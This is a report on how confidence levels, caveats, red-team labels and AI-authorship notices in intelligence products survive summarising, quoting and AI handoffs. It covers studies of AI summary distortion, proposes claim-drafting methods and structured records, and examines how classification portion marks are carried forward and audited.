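Kwon first tested ten claims, all from office work, and found that caveats in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" survived 3.7 percentage points more often than bracketed asides, a gap too small to rule out chance. With sixty claims from seven kinds of writing, the gap was about 15 points on the same two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 30.3% of the labelled caveats and 14.4% of the asides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 56.1% and 40.8%. A caveat counted as lost if the model dropped the whole claim. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it includes a replication whose prediction Kwon registered in advance.

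### AI summaries that broaden the claim

The largest experiment on single summaries, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), tested whether AI models broaden the claims they summarise. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity or group it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". An equivalent change in intelligence analysis would turn "the brigade moved in 13 of 20 past cases" into "Country B moves its brigade in a crisis".

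Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
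| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy worsened results for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request might backfire in the same way as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

Newer models mostly did worse too. LLaMA's broad summaries rose from 51 with version 2 to 89 with version 3.3. Claude's rose from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions, although none of the three differed significantly from the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with 41 broad summaries, fewer than ChatGPT-4o.

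These numbers measure a problem close to label loss but distinct from it, because many of the broader claims still contained "may" or "suggests". A summary can keep the likelihood and still overstate what it applies to. The four scores above would not capture that error unless the agency also treated scope as a label.

### AI rewrites that sound surer than the original

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five AI models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The models had to either paraphrase each sentence or change its style, to newspaper copy for the papers and plain language for the radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with its source, with neither labelled, and judged whether one sounded more certain.

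Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task. It changed more often in science than in radiology, and most often when a model wrote newspaper copy. Most models raised the certainty of claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B more often lowered the certainty of radiology findings.

These figures are less precise than their decimals imply because they rest on subjective judgments. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scorer matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable substitute for human raters, but what it measures is still imprecise. People would probably find it easier to agree on whether the words "low confidence" are still in a text than on how sure the text sounds.

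The rates were lower when the models worked on whole documents. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of matched claims from academic abstracts and in 2% to 5% of matched sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues did not check this version of the scoring as thoroughly.

Larger and newer models reduced distortion somewhat, but not reliably. In the newspaper task, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher rate than its smallest version, at 46.1% against 44.3%. Newer models have come out since, so these rates may be out of date.

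Instructions helped here, unlike in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, not to invent anything and not to change the certainty. The distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper copy. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards more certain claims, which suggests that instructions should name what to preserve. The remaining errors roughly cancelled out on average, but that doesn't help a commander who acts on a single judgment.

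Studies disagree on whether it helps to lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a lower temperature, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reported that controlling the temperature reduced distortion over repeated translations. But when Belem and colleagues set it to zero, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more certainty. There is no obvious setting to recommend, so an agency would have to test its own model on its own products.

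### How people compare

Peters and Chin-Yee made the best comparison with people. They used 100 medical articles that medical experts had already summarised for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of the human ones of containing a broad conclusion. Claude, which did best on the abstracts, was not part of this comparison.

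Belem and colleagues applied their scoring to published news sentences about the same scientific findings. Certainty differed from the original in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the AI rewrites. They note that the comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had their own goals and more context.

People did better than AI models in both comparisons, but they were professional writers who had presumably read the source carefully. An aide with ten minutes to fill a slide may do no better than an AI model. An agency could test this by giving both the same product and the same limit.

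### Lost sources and altered quotations

Attribution is a label too, and AI systems often get it wrong when they use news reports to answer questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this in May and June 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, with instructions to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

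The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, which included errors in direct quotations, affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three assistants had them in less than 25% of theirs. The BBC had run an earlier round, and the share of answers in its own sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Newer versions did better here, whereas they had mostly done worse on scientific abstracts.

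When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer presented lines from a satirical radio segment as information from Radio France, without mentioning that they were jokes. It also added words to a quotation. The error resembles the loss of a red-team label, because in both cases readers see a flat claim under a trusted name. This single example doesn't show how often labels are lost.

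*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a similar change in AI answers based on documents. The model presented a person's concerns, quoted in a news article, as its own assertions.

### Why four handoffs may not multiply

Suppose a product goes through four handoffs on its way to a decision-maker: an AI summary, a briefer's slide, an aide's memo and an official's remarks in a meeting. If each handoff keeps a label 80% of the time, independently of the others, the share that survives all four is

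0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

or 41%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a general version of this rule for a signal that passes along a chain of AI agents. The signal shrinks by the same factor at each independent step, unless somebody adds new evidence.

Independence here means that whether one handoff would drop a label is unrelated to whether another would. Handoffs often aren't independent. If each of the four handoffs would drop a fifth of the original labels, 80% of the labels survive when all four would drop the same fifth, but only 20% survive when each would drop a different fifth.

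There are good reasons to expect some overlap in what is lost at each step. Footnotes are easy for anyone to cut, and one round of shortening leaves less to cut in the next. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a short news article about library renovations through 100 steps, telling it each time to share the important parts. They repeated this 100 times and tracked 26 details. Most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. After that, about nine details remained and the text hardly changed. The name of the city always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, but this is based on only two hedges in one article. Quotations and percentages lasted one to three steps.

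In a second experiment, ten texts that made the same points about artificial sweeteners with very different degrees of certainty were relayed. Afterwards, they were all near the middle of the certainty scale. If that happened to intelligence products, low-confidence and high-confidence judgments would sound alike. A text that set out three viewpoints kept, on average, fewer than one of them, so dissents in intelligence products may also be lost.

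Losses can also build up with every step. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, but radiology sentences kept changing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. They note that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty, so there was more to lose. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) also found that, in a chain of AI agents working on financial figures, the chance that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between stages to 89.3% at the last.

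Neither pattern is inevitable. Zeng gave AI models briefs containing twelve facts and asked them to pass on every one. After six handoffs, a strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%. The facts included deadlines and prohibitions but no hedges, so the result doesn't show that a strong model would preserve "low confidence". But it suggests that passing text along does little damage in itself, and that most of the loss comes from asking a model to decide what is important. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's handoffs, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, so a reversed label would probably survive too.

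An agency should measure label survival across a whole chain of handoffs directly, instead of estimating it by compounding the rate for a single handoff. This means comparing the version after each handoff with the original and tracking each label separately, which also shows where each label disappears.

Some labels may affect the next AI system only when other information accompanies them. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far one agent's opinion pulled the next agent's in the same direction. The pull was 0.097 when the message contained a position, a confidence score and written reasons. It fell to 0.021 without the reasons, but only to 0.067 without the numbers. A slide that keeps "low confidence" but drops "because it rests on one imagery pass" may have little effect on a model that reads it, so it makes sense to score the source description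 separately from the confidence label.

### How far the results carry over to intelligence

None of these experiments used intelligence products or measured how often a confidence level in an agency's wording, a formal dissent, a red-team label or a notice of AI authorship survives an excerpt. The finding most likely to apply to intelligence products is that AI models often lose or change qualifiers when they shorten or restyle a text, but the percentages will probably differ.

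Labels could survive better in intelligence analysis, because the likelihood terms come from a fixed list and people inside an agency know what they mean. Radiology had the lowest distortion rates in the experiments and may be the nearest equivalent, because its reports also make judgments about particular cases and have settled conventions for expressing doubt.

Other features make labels easier to lose. Directive 203 keeps the confidence level and the likelihood in separate sentences, so a three-sentence summary can omit the confidence level and still read well. A range such as "55–80%" may be lost too, since percentages disappeared quickly from the library article. A notice of AI authorship at the top of a product is as easy to leave out as NGA's template. A reasonable guess is that likelihood words survive best and authorship notices worst, but this is untested.

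The experiments also leave out the simplest case, in which a person copies a paragraph word for word. A label then survives only if it is inside the copied text, so the survival rate depends on where people start and stop copying.

The survival rate also misses doubts that were never labelled, because it covers only labels in the original product. An AI system may choose between two readings of an image early in its work and never mention the doubt in its draft. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that final answers can sound confident for this reason. Such a product could still score 100% if every label it does contain survives.

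Agencies can start measuring without a full experiment. They presumably have many slides and memos on file, along with the products these drew on, and two people could score 200 slides and memos for surviving labels in a few days. The sample would miss whatever officials said aloud or wrote elsewhere, but it would come from real work done under deadlines.

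## Writing claims so that a quotation carries its own qualifier

When people quote a sentence from an intelligence product, they leave behind any caveat stated elsewhere on the page. Writers can't control what people quote, but they can put the qualifier inside the sentences most likely to be quoted. For example, readers who see only "Country B will probably move a second brigade" can still tell that the move is uncertain.

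In 1975 Anthony Cordesman, who evaluated intelligence products for the secretary of defense's office, complained that they often failed to state the limits of their evidence. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that he also said many of the products that did list limits buried them in the text or put them only in footnotes and annexes. A reader who receives only one quoted sentence won't see a limit stated in a footnote.

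### Omission and alteration

An aide can quote the main judgment of the Country B sample without its confidence level by copying only that sentence, because the confidence level is in the next one. The quotation is accurate, and a colleague who searches the original for those words will find them. To leave out the likelihood as well, the aide has to delete "likely (55–80%)" from the middle of the sentence, and a search for the shortened sentence will find no match in the original.

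The main argument for putting a qualifier inside a claim is that people quoting the claim can't leave the qualifier out without altering the sentence. Someone copying in a hurry will keep it by default. Editing is still possible, but anyone who wants to remove the qualifier has to misquote the agency or mark the gap with an ellipsis, and a reader who has the original can prove the change.

A CIA statement from January 2025 shows how this can work. The agency assessed "with low confidence" that the COVID-19 pandemic was "more likely" to have a research-related origin than a natural one, CBS News reported. The Daily Mail's headline was "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Because "more likely" is part of the CIA's claim, the headline writer could not have produced this by cutting words from the sentence and had to use new ones. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, compared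 the headline with the CIA's assessment and rated it "Misrepresents source", though many of the headline's readers probably never saw the correction.

The comparison was possible because the CIA's sentence was public. When the original is classified, only people with access can check a quotation against it. In the Iraq case, the public waited nine months for extracts.

A quoted fragment can also leave out the qualifier. A memo can report that the agency expects Country B to "move a second missile brigade to its coast", and every quoted word is genuine. Paraphrase is a bigger gap, because a summary changes most of the words anyway, so failing to find its wording in the source proves nothing. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, the hedges were already inside the sentences, but AI models still often changed how certain those sentences sounded. The argument for this method is therefore strong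 when text is copied but weak when it is summarised.

### Why "we judge" came off so easily

The 2002 estimate on Iraq put the qualifier in the same sentence as the claim: "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents." The public white paper still omitted it. Because "We judge that" comes at the start and the words after it form a complete sentence, anyone can start copying at "Iraq" and get a flat statement that matches the original word for word.

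The qualifier would have been harder to strip from "Iraq probably has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents". In its sentence on chemical stocks, the white paper dropped the opening warning about thin evidence but kept the "probably" next to the verb. This is only weak evidence that position matters, since the drafters had been asked to avoid "we" and both of the dropped phrases contained it, which may be why they were cut.

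Readers also learn little from "we judge" by itself. In 2005 the National Intelligence Council began printing a box in its estimates (reproduced in Marchio) to explain that statements with such phrases "are not facts, proof, or knowledge". People who see only a quotation from an estimate won't see that explanation. An editor can't replace "we judge" with "probably" without asking the analysts, because only they can supply a likelihood. The analysts can also keep "we judge", which helps to meet a requirement in Directive 203 to distinguish information from judgments, as long as it isn't the only qualifier in the sentence.

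"The red team argues that" and "we have low confidence that" look much stronger than "we judge that", but a quotation can also omit them by starting after "that". The same is true of "One untested source reports that Country B has ordered a second brigade to the coast". "One untested source reports an order to send a second brigade to the coast" avoids this, because the words after "reports" are not a complete sentence.

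A person or a program can test any sentence by checking every run of consecutive words in it. If any run is a complete sentence that states the claim without its label, a quotation could omit the label.

### Drafting a claim step by step

1. Mark what people will quote. This is usually the headline, the first sentence of a paragraph, anything with a number in it, a caption or a row of a table. Software can help. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, describe a system that picks out a document's central sentences and then adds the context each one needs.
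2. Put the likelihood next to the verb, as in "will probably move". "It is probable that Country B will move" fails the quotation test. A percentage can go beside the word, which most of the readers who answered a 1976 Defense Intelligence Agency survey liked.
3. If the evidence is weak, make it the subject of the sentence and follow it with a noun, as in "one untested source reports an order".
4. Write a headline that is true when it stands alone. "Second brigade heads for coast" undoes a careful paragraph.
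5. Repeat the labels in every row of a table. A note underneath such as "all judgments are low confidence" disappears when somebody copies one row.
6. Give red-team claims to a named advocate, who must appear in every sentence. A header covers a whole paragraph on the page but none of the sentences that people take from it. The advocate can be a person, a team or an AI system with an assigned role.
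7. Replace "it", "this judgment" and "the move" with the things they refer to.
8. Apply the quotation test to each sentence.

The qualifier also has to be informative. "Country B may move a second brigade" keeps its "may" when quoted, but it tells the reader little because it would be true of almost any country with two brigades. Directive 203 tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and using "may" repeatedly is an easy way to avoid them.

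### The Country B sample, one sentence at a time

The left-hand column has sentences from the original sample, as a reader would see them in a memo. The right-hand column is the complete new version when read from top to bottom.

| Original sentence, quoted alone | What its reader is missing | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI system drafted this assessment." | Which assessment | "An AI system drafted this assessment of Country B's missile forces." |
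| "Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days." | The weak evidence, confidence level, dissent and AI authorship | "One imagery pass and one untested source make a second missile brigade's move to Country B's coast within 60 days likely (55–80%)." |
| "We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one imagery pass and one untested source." | Which judgment | "We have low confidence in our forecast of a second missile brigade on Country B's coast." |
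| "It reads the same imagery as preparation for an inland exercise and judges the move unlikely (20–45%)." | Who disagrees, and with what | "One office dissents from the agency's forecast for Country B, reading the imagery as preparation for an inland exercise and judging a coastal move unlikely (20–45%)." |
| "Country B means to attack." | The red-team label | "The red-team advocate, whose task is to argue one side, accuses Country B of planning an attack." |
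| "One brigade is enough to deter its neighbours, so a second makes sense only for a first strike, and Country B wants it in place before the storm season." | The red-team label | "The red-team advocate treats one brigade as enough for deterrence, a second as useful only for a first strike, and the storm season as Country B's deadline." |

The headline changes from "Country B: missile forces on the coast" to "Thin evidence points to a second missile brigade on Country B's coast". The sentence that introduced the red-team argument is no longer needed, because the mention of the advocate now identifies the argument as the red team's.

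The red-team sentences improve most, because nobody can cut the new version down to "Country B means to attack". It uses "accuses Country B of planning" and "treats one brigade as enough" to avoid clauses beginning with "that", which would contain a complete sentence someone could quote on its own.

The main judgment improves less. It now includes its evidence as well as its likelihood, but anyone who quotes it alone still leaves out the confidence level, the dissent and the notice of AI authorship. The notice applies to every sentence, so this method would require repeating it in each one. A short code on each paragraph works better for the notice.

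### Directive 203's one-sentence rule

Directive 203 bans stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so a one-sentence quotation from a product that follows the rule can include only one of them. An analyst therefore cannot add the confidence level to the main judgment by writing "We have low confidence that Country B will likely move a second brigade".

NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper that uses information up to April 2019, traces the rule to complaints from senior readers, who found it confusing when analysts combined probability and confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and the writers of the President's Daily Brief to state the two separately. The 2015 directive extended this instruction to all the agencies. One analyst had earlier blamed the confusion on trying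 to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

The paper illustrates the rule with an invented pair of sentences: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment". It calls a second pair, which combines "almost certainly" with "low confidence", nonsensical, presumably because nobody can be nearly certain of an invasion on evidence they barely trust. According to NIU, the same factors determine both the probability label and the confidence label, and separating the two did not end the confusion.

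Official texts sometimes put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. In 2021, six years after the directive's rule against this took effect, ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". Anyone who quotes the whole sentence passes on both labels. The CIA's 2025 statement came close to breaking the rule, but "more likely than" compares two explanations and isn't one of the directive's terms, and the directive may not apply to a press statement.

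An agency that wants to follow the rule could describe the weakness of the evidence in the sentence instead of giving a confidence level, as the rewritten main judgment does with "one imagery pass and one untested source". This assumes that such a description isn't a "confidence level", which the directive bans combining with likelihood. The interpretation rests on the directive's example, "high confidence", and on its instruction in the same part that analysts explain the causes of their uncertainty, including the type, age and amount of information. ODNI does not appear to have published a ruling that settles the point.

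Cardillo's guidance supports this reading because it defined confidence mainly as trust in the sources. A reader who learns that a forecast depends on one untested source knows most of what "low confidence" would have conveyed, and also knows what would improve the forecast.

The strongest objection is that the rule may not achieve its purpose, because readers who confuse likelihood with confidence may also confuse likelihood with weak evidence. The analysts already took the untested source into account when they chose 55–80%, but a reader who sees both in one sentence may discount the estimate again and treat the move as a coin toss. Plain descriptions also vary from writer to writer, so readers can't compare them across products as they can with high, moderate and low. Some low confidence has little to do with sources, since agencies have also based it on the number of assumptions, the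 difficulty of the question and the risk of deception.

The substitution seems permissible, and worth making in the few sentences that people will quote, as long as the next sentence still gives the confidence level. That sentence should say what the confidence level applies to without stating a likelihood, as in "We have low confidence in our forecast of a second missile brigade on Country B's coast". The product then loses no information, and each sentence can be quoted alone.

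Directive 206 requires agencies to remove sourcing information before public release, which creates another problem. The original sample still reads well without "one imagery pass and one untested source", but the rewritten judgment loses its subject, and someone has to repair it. They could fill the gap with "Limited evidence makes", so readers would at least know that the evidence was limited.

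### Records with required fields

An AI system that writes free prose can forget any of these steps. It can instead fill in a record for each claim, with software turning the record into sentences. For Country B, the records might look like this:

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence | Basis | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second missile brigade's move to Country B's coast within 60 days | Likely (55–80%) | Low | One imagery pass and one untested source | Agency judgment |
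| A second missile brigade's move to Country B's coast within 60 days | Unlikely (20–45%) | Not stated | The same imagery, read as preparation for an inland exercise | Dissent by one office |
| A planned attack by Country B | Not assessed | Not assessed | The red-team advocate's reasoning | Red-team argument |

The claims are noun phrases, so someone who copies a single cell doesn't get a complete statement. The second row repeats the claim in full because "same as above" would mean nothing if that row were copied alone.

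The software first rejects any record that has an empty field or a likelihood term outside the directive's list. It then chooses a template according to the purpose. For an agency judgment, the template could be "[basis] make(s) [claim] [likelihood]", followed by a second sentence with the confidence level. The template applies the one-sentence rule, so nobody has to remember it. For a red-team argument, the template starts with the advocate. The software can also use the same record to produce a slide, a caption or a table row.

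A table row is useful here because it can hold the likelihood and the confidence level side by side. The directive's rule is about sentences, so it arguably doesn't cover table rows, but ODNI does require visual analytic content to meet the other standards. In Kwon's tests, caveats survived compression more often in a labelled field than in brackets, which is some evidence in favour of named fields.

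*From Articles to Premises* (2026) uses a similar design to make the evidence in fact-checking articles reusable. An AI model rewrites each piece of evidence so that it makes sense alone, and attaches an identifier that leads back to the original passage. It also labels each piece as a quotation, statistic, document, background or other. An identifier would be a useful sixth field for intelligence, because a reader with access could look up the passage behind a quoted claim.

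An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that intelligence agencies' analytic standards still assume long written reports. It calls for "structured analytic observations" and dashboards that show uncertainty and confidence, but warns that very good graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports.

Required fields guarantee that a label is present, but not that it is right. NIU mentions an apparent default to "moderate" confidence in most products, and a compulsory field would make such a habit easier for both analysts and AI systems. "Not assessed" could become another default, so the software should accept it only for red-team claims. The label is also no longer guaranteed to be present if someone asks another AI model to polish the finished prose.

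### Research on sentences that stand alone

Records help with new products, but for existing ones an AI system would have to rewrite sentences that depend on their surroundings. Researchers call this decontextualisation. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires that a reader can understand the rewritten sentence with no context, and that it keeps the truth-conditional meaning the original had in its context. Truth-conditional meaning is what would have to be the case for the sentence to be true, which excludes anything the sentence merely implies.

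In one study, annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences so that each would make sense on its own. About 30% already did, about 60% did after small edits, and about 10% depended too much on the surrounding text. The most common problems included pronouns such as "they" and surnames without first names. In 7% of a sample of 200, annotators also added a phrase that limits the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

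Sentences in intelligence products would probably be harder to make stand alone than sentences in Wikipedia. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot showed that news and literary texts were harder, and they found technical articles harder than popular ones. Even on Wikipedia, people didn't fully agree about which sentences could stand alone.

The definition also doesn't clearly cover who made a claim and why, which matters for labels. "Country B means to attack" is easy to understand without context, and the same fact would make it true in a memo or a red-team paragraph. On a strict reading, the sentence is therefore perfectly decontextualised even after it loses its red-team label. One of the paper's examples suggests a remedy. Annotators disagreed about whether a sentence on the death of Castor could stand alone, and two of them solved the problem by adding "In Greek mythology".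 A red-team argument needs the same kind of frame, preferably somewhere other than the start of the sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) offer a more useful test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They argue that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change a fact-checker's verdict. In their example, John Smith supports government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. To apply the test, software writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gathers evidence for each version separately and compares the verdicts.

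An agency could decide whether a label belongs in the sentence itself by asking whether adding it would change what a reader does. Adding the red-team label to "Country B means to attack" plainly would. The exact date of the imagery pass can stay in a source note, since adding it to the main judgment might not change what the reader does.

Claimify, the system Metropolitansky and Larson built, also declines to extract a claim when readers would be unlikely to agree on what the sentence means. Similarly, an AI system that rewrites intelligence should ask an analyst if it can't determine whether "this judgment" refers to the forecast or the dissent. Claimify often puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace". The brackets show what the system added, but they are easy to delete.

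Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that a stand-alone claim should include only as much context as it needs to be unambiguous. "Ann Jansson won a medal" could refer to more than one person, so it needs "the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth and club could make the claim harder to verify, because a document that confirms the medal may not mention them, and a fact-checker would then count the whole claim as unsupported.

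They measured this risk on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. Their software added context to each claim, and an AI model wrote articles that supported the central fact but not one of the added details. With a loose instruction to add context, 13.4% of all the claims went from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a stricter one. The researchers inspected those cases and judged that 72.5% of the first group and 43.8% of the second contained too much context, which is about 10% and 2% of all the claims.

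If the forecast about Country B cites "one imagery pass" and a second satellite pass arrives tomorrow, that label will be out of date, and a reader who notices may distrust the forecast too. Two labels per sentence is probably a reasonable limit, and any others can go in sentences of their own.

AI models can now learn from a few examples how to rewrite a sentence so that it stands alone. *Get the gist?* (2023) takes this approach, whereas Choi and colleagues trained their model on more than 11,000 examples. *Get the gist?* also distinguishes this task from summarising, because a sentence in a summary may still depend on its context. An agency that wants summaries it can safely quote should therefore ask for sentences that stand alone, as well as for brevity.

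Nobody appears to have tested whether a qualifier inside a claim survives more often than the same qualifier in the next sentence. An agency could start with the two versions of the Country B sample. It could give each version to half of a group of aides and AI models to summarize under the same word limit, then compare how often the label survives.

### What the wording costs

The new Country B version has 131 words, including its headline, which is 11% more than the original's 118. The human rewrites in Choi and colleagues' tests were about 23% longer than the originals. On a slide with a fixed size, the extra words displace other content.

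The text also becomes repetitive. "Country B" appears seven times instead of four, and every red-team sentence starts with the same advocate. Someone who reads the whole page doesn't need this repetition, but there is some evidence that people who read only an excerpt like the result. Choi and colleagues showed raters two answers to a search query, an original sentence and a version rewritten to stand alone. Raters preferred the stand-alone version 730 times and the original 426 times, and had no preference 364 times. But the raters varied a great deal, and an official who reads a briefing every morning may tire of the repetition sooner than they would.

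The rewritten key judgment is also duller than the original, "Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days", because it replaces the verb with a long noun phrase. A compromise is "Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days, judging by one imagery pass and one untested source". This reads well and keeps "likely", but someone quoting it can stop at "days" and leave out the evidence. Writers could accept that risk in most of a product and use the stiffer version for headlines, red-team claims and judgments that could start a war.

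Some readers want judgments without qualifiers. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the directive's seven-point scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely, when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. The contributor says the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call. This is a fair complaint about the scale, but less so about qualifiers in general, since "Country B will probably move" is as easy to say on the phone as "Country B will move".

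If a reader asks for a one-line summary, someone will write it, so the analyst might as well do it and include the qualifier. "Thin evidence points to a second missile brigade on Country B's coast" is only one word longer than "Country B will move a second missile brigade to its coast."

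## Marking each paragraph and carrying the marks into summaries

American agencies already put short codes on the paragraphs of classified documents, but these show who may read the text, not how reliable it is. An agency could add codes for AI authorship, confidence and red-team purpose. Its experience with the security codes gives some idea of how well the new ones would stay attached.

### What a mark such as (S//NF) says

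The mark (S//NF) has two parts, separated by a double slash. "S" is the classification level, Secret. "NF" is short for NOFORN, a dissemination control that bars release to foreigners. The other levels are (TS) for Top Secret and (C) for Confidential, and (U) marks a paragraph as unclassified. A control can also name who may receive the text. The sample memo in *Marking Classified Information* has the line "SECRET//REL USA, GBR", which permits release to Britain.

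The rules come from three documents. The first two are Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, and its implementing regulation, 32 CFR Part 2001. According to a National Archives booklet, they together prescribe one uniform system. eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, shows that the regulation still relied on "the Order" as of 6 August 2026. The third document is Intelligence Community Directive 710, ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), which sets out the details for intelligence agencies. This is the latest version in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, and ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026, under the same notice of review as Directive 505. All three documents therefore appear to be in force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's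 *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) notes that executive orders govern almost the whole system, so a president could change most of it without Congress.

The mark goes immediately before the text it applies to. That text is usually a paragraph, but titles, bullets, tables and charts also need marks, and Directive 710 requires them for metadata too. Each mark applies only to its own portion. A Secret bullet does not make the paragraph above it Secret, and the mark on an email's subject line covers only the words in that line. The whole document takes the highest level of any portion, and that level appears at the top and bottom of the page.

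A mark in front of a paragraph fails the quotation test from the previous section, just as "we judge" did. Anyone who copies from the first word, or copies only a later sentence, leaves the mark behind. Security marks rely on a duty to copy the mark along with the text.

### The duty to carry a mark forward

When people quote, paraphrase or restate classified information in a new document, they must mark the new text to match its source. This is called derivative classification. A briefer who rewrites every word of a Secret paragraph still has to write (S) in front of the result. This gives marking an advantage over careful wording, which a paraphrase can lose.

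The regulation also requires the new document to identify the person who marked it and name its source on a "Derived From" line. If there are several sources, the line reads "Multiple Sources" and a list of them must accompany the document. Anyone who forwards an email must mark it to reflect the whole string of messages and attachments. Under Directive 710, dissemination controls follow the information into any new format or medium unless the originator agrees to remove them.

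However, the reason for the original classification does not carry forward. A reader of the new memo learns that a paragraph is Secret, but not whether disclosing it would expose a source or a weapons system. This does little harm, because the reader has to protect the paragraph either way. But a confidence code should be copied with its reason, because the reason shows the reader what evidence is missing.

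Most classification decisions carry existing marks forward. According to the Knight Institute, agencies reported about 49 million of these derivative decisions in 2017 and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The government has not published a total since, because the agencies' figures were too poor and inconsistent to use.

### How often security marks are missing or wrong

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 led inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, to check how well staff followed these rules. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2014) found marking errors in 65% of 231 documents and emails. At the Defense Department, 70% of the documents checked had discrepancies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. The DoD Office of Inspector General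 named incorrect marking as the most common kind. Auditors at the Justice Department found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, Courthouse News reported. The errors included missing, incomplete and incorrect portion marks, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

The health department did better. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Originally and derivatively classified documents met most federal requirements* found that seven (16%) of the 43 documents it examined lacked portion marks and the other 36 met every requirement.

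These figures don't mean that most marks are wrong. A classified document contains many marks, and one error is enough to put it in the auditors' total. Suppose a document has 20 marks and each is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%, close to the Energy Department's figure. The audits are compatible with a system in which nearly every mark is right. They are also compatible with a much worse one, since the published percentages count documents instead of marks. An agency that tests new codes should count both.

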